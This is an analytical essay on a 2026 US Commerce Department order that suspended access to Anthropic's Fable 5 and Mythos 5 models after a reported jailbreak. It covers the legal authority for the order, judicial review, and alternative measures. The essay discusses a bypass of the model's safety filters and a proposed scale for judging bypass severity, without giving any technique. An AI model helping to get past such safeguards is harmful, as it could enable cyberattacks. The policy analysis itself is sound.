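David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his "AI czar", gave the administration's account on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown how to jailbreak Fable 5, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He claimed the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He also wrote that officials had acted "reluctantly", and denied that Anthropic's dispute with the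 Pentagon was the reason (Reece 2026). A Chinese group had reportedly gained access to the model (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*).

Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested, at least eight in all, could do that too.

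Both accounts could be partly true. Anthropic sets Fable 5's filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Someone can therefore get past the filters without reaching anything dangerous, and Anthropic thinks this is what happened. A universal jailbreak would be far more serious because it would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities, but Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5 when the controls ended.

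Anthropic had an interest in calling the problem minor, and it chose which models to test. But it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and saw a copy of the findings, also thought the work was defensive, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). But Mayer Brown cites public reports that the bypass gave access to unrestricted abilities, such as finding previously unknown flaws, which contradicts Anthropic's account. The public evidence favours Anthropic, though partly because the government has published so little.

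### The "is informed" letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for particular exports. The bureau has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually sales to specific customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it covered foreign nationals everywhere.

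One of the two provisions Lutnick cited, section 744.22 of the export regulations, deals with the risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. These include China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. Yet the order also restricted a programmer in Canada and a hospital in France. The Harvard Law Review notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

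The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions, including whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process in the same section (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026).

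Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but he said that "is informed" letters do not need their formal approval. This may well be true of the letters in general, but it does not clearly answer the question about section 4817, which is a separate power with its own procedure.

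### Whether remote use is an export

Fable 5 runs on computers that Anthropic controls, and users receive its answers but not its weights. Under the export regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The order therefore depended on treating access to a model as a release of the technology behind it.

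The bureau's own past statements count against that view. According to Harvard Law Review, the bureau explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release unless it reveals the underlying technology. Mayer Brown cites bureau opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give the bureau power over remote access. Legislators would hardly have needed the bill if the bureau already had that power.

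The government's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, which transfers some of the technology. Harvard Law Review answers that skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the version a computer runs, but the regulations still exclude that version from deemed exports.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggests another theory. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so they might cover an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon. But Lutnick restricted the models, not dangerous answers. A model's weights are the easiest part of it to defend as controlled technology, but a rule limited to weights would have affected only employees with access to them, so Fable 5 could have stayed online.

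Rozenshtein still found the government's legal framework plausible, and Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. That worry may have been sound even if the statute did not authorise the order.

### Limits on court review

A company would have had trouble getting a judge to decide any of this. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its sections on judicial review (statute text on govinfo), so a developer can't use the usual argument that an agency acted arbitrarily.

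The exemption may also prevent court review. Nobody may sue the federal government without its consent, which the Administrative Procedure Act normally gives. In the Ninth Circuit's *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), 22 states and the District of Columbia challenged rules on computer files for 3D-printed guns. Two of the three judges held that Congress had made the Commerce Department's export decisions, in effect, unreviewable. The third, Robert Whaley, objected that the new rules would escape appropriate oversight.

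That ruling does not bind courts in Washington, D.C., and a developer might still argue that an order violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute. If a case went ahead, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Judicial review of agency action* (2020) would allow the government to show classified evidence to the judge without letting the other side see it.

Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs programmers in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Lutnick had exceeded his authority. It described the harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped the suit after the controls ended. No court ruled on whether the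 order was lawful. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the formally voluntary process in the June executive order.

### The case for the order

Officials who believed Sacks's account had good reason to act at once. If the bypass gave criminals or foreign spies the hacking ability of Mythos 5, they could have broken into important networks while lawyers argued about definitions. Waiting risked a theft of secrets that the government could not undo, whereas it could lift a suspension that proved mistaken. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out this reasoning as an export lawyer might see it, with officials stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later. Lutnick also had no law designed for the purpose, so he used existing export-control law.

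Amazon was a credible source for the warning because it stood to lose money if Anthropic got into trouble, although it also develops its own AI models. Kessler testified that the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. If that evaluation drew on secret intelligence about foreign hackers, officials could not have published it safely. The lack of public evidence is therefore only weak evidence that the government had none.

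The administration also says it tried a voluntary solution first. Anthropic thought the bypass too minor to justify withdrawing the model, but in less than three weeks it trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company could evidently meet the request to fix the problem. According to Transformer, an unnamed official also justified the shutdown by saying the government needed a few weeks to strengthen its own systems.

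These arguments support a brief emergency order better than 18 days without reasons. Officials could have shared secret evidence with Congress, since the four members who wrote to Lutnick offered to meet in a classified setting. The refused request is also less clear than Sacks made it sound. Reuters reported that the administration contacted Anthropic on the Friday it sent the letter. If that was the first contact about the bypass, the company had hours to respond, and it had seen no written evidence. The four members asked exactly how long Anthropic had been given.

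Some critics suspected that the bypass was a pretext. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The two later rulings in that dispute reached opposite results, and neither concerned the June order. An official with a grudge can still have a good reason to act, and published reasons would have made it easier to tell whether there was one in this case.

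### What the models added to the danger

The government's public case for a danger finding consists of Lutnick's reference to foreign military intelligence, Sacks's remark about a cyberweapon, and Kessler's reference to an evaluation. When members of Congress pressed Kessler on who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers have tested both its old and new safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure prompted the order. But CAISI may have reached this view only after 12 June, and strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap.

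A full statement of reasons would have identified something an attacker could do with Fable 5, once its safeguards were bypassed, but not with other available models such as GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7. If there was nothing, the bypass added almost no risk, however much damage a cyberattack might do. Officials could instead have argued that a bypass found so soon after release suggested worse ones would follow. That prediction is reasonable, but they would have had to weigh it against the thousands of hours that government and private testers had spent without finding a universal jailbreak.

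Anthropic has since proposed a scale for such comparisons and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. On this scale, a bypass is more severe if it gives an attacker much more capability than existing tools do, works for many kinds of attack, needs little effort to turn into a real attack, and is easy to find. The bypass Amazon found would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right, but it might score higher on the others. The scale would also be useful to regulators, but they should not let developers decide what score is acceptable.

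Mythos 5 needed a separate explanation. People with access could use it for hacking without bypassing strong safeguards, and Anthropic itself says it can find and exploit flaws better than any other model. Its marginal risk was therefore plausibly large, but it depended on whether people who would misuse it could get access. The explanation would have covered how users were vetted and any evidence that a Chinese group had gained access.

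Officials would also have had to explain why they issued no order against GPT-5.5. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, and the Cato Institute argue that a genuine security concern should have led to similar orders against similar models. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration also pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, so it did not single out Anthropic entirely. OpenAI's compliance may be why it received no order, but that does not explain why officials took no action on GPT-5.5, which was already on sale.

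### Whether a nationality rule could reduce it

The R Street Institute explains why a rule against foreign users is poorly suited to keeping a model from foreign spies. AI companies do not ask for users' nationality when they register, people can easily disguise their location, and an American can pass the model's answers to anyone. A foreign intelligence service would be better than most at getting around the rule, while honest foreign users, such as an engineer in Toronto, would obey it. American criminals could also have kept their access, because the rule applied only to foreigners.

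The order reduced the danger only because Anthropic could not comply with it as written and shut the models down completely, which does stop misuse of a hosted model. Transformer believes that officials expected this and wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone. If so, the government needed to justify banning American users as well, and export law is not meant to control what Americans may use at home.

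It is also hard to judge whether the shutdown worked, because officials described its aim differently at different times. If they wanted to keep the models from foreign military intelligence, restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July is hard to explain. If they wanted Anthropic to repair the bypass, they had a reason to suspend Fable 5 until the new filter was ready, but not Mythos 5. If they needed time to strengthen government systems, both models should have stayed offline until that work was done, yet the reported grounds for lifting the controls concern Anthropic's commitments. In a statement of reasons, officials would have chosen an aim and specified what would end the order, which the four members of Congress also asked them to explain.

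The rule may even have slowed the repair. Rozenshtein pointed out that barring Anthropic's foreign employees could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick did not exempt those employees for Mythos 5 until two weeks later.

### Milder measures

The administration presented the order as a last resort after Anthropic refused to act. That explains why officials stopped relying on persuasion, but they still had several possible orders to choose from. Lutnick could have required Anthropic to fix the bypass within a few days and suspended Fable 5 only if the company failed to do so. He could also have left Mythos 5 out, or restricted both models only in the countries that section 744.22 covers.

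The government's later decisions are good evidence that milder measures were possible. On 26 June it allowed vetted access to Mythos 5, and on 30 June it accepted Fable 5 with a new filter. When the filter blocks a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. The filter is much less burdensome than a shutdown, though Anthropic admits that it also blocks more of the harmless requests made during routine coding.

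On 12 June, Anthropic had not yet built the filter and officials had no approved list. Suspending Fable 5 for some days while they examined the bypass therefore seems defensible, if they believed Amazon's report showed a serious problem. The case for suspending Mythos 5 is weaker, because that model was already limited to vetted partners. Officials could have started from Anthropic's list of partners and removed anyone they did not trust.

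For the longer term, Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could identify the technical features that cause concern and publish a control covering every model that has them. Other developers would then know whether the control applied to their models. A statement of reasons would have explained why each of these options was too slow or too weak.

### Costs to defenders and customers

Officials said little publicly about the order's drawbacks, apart from Sacks's remark that the administration acted reluctantly. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, asked officials to lift the order. Allied governments had been using Mythos to look for flaws in critical systems and suddenly lost access, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of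 people.

These figures overstate the loss from Fable 5, because Anthropic's other models stayed online and customers could turn to competitors. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as Fable 5, as the critics' evidence suggests, the bypass added little danger, but defenders also lost little on those tasks. The danger and the loss were both larger with Mythos 5, since no other model could fully replace it. A hospital or power company halfway through repairing its software may have been exposed for longer because of the order.

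The order may also do lasting diplomatic damage. Some European politicians called the order proof that Washington has a "kill switch" for their technology, and the R Street Institute expects other countries to develop their own models or find other suppliers. If they do, the United States will have less control over dangerous models in future. Officials could reasonably accept that damage to prevent a serious attack. To show that they had weighed the damage, they would have needed to estimate how many defenders lost access and for how long, and to set a date for reconsidering the order.

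### Amodei's call for a power to block deployment

On 10 June, two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a law that would let the government stop dangerous models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that regulators should block or reverse a release that does not meet high safety standards. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test models above a compute threshold. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects.

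Amodei limited the power he asked for to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The AI researcher Yann LeCun blamed the June order on Amodei's "fear mongering", but it is consistent to ask for a power with safeguards and to object when a government acts without them. The order concerned one of Amodei's four risks, but it lacked a published assessment by an independent tester and any visible protection against favouritism.

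Amodei's proposal would not have prevented the whole dispute. Outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had already examined Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and the bypass became known afterwards. A regulator would still have had to decide within days whether to withdraw a model that had passed its tests, and Amodei's list includes no emergency procedure. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, would rather assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, whether or not the public can use them, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). That would give officials recent test results to compare with a report like Amazon's.

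The draft bill Anthropic later pitched to lawmakers is stricter because it would leave the decision to a federal judge. On the public evidence, the Fable 5 bypass would have fallen far short of the bill's threshold for imminent harm.
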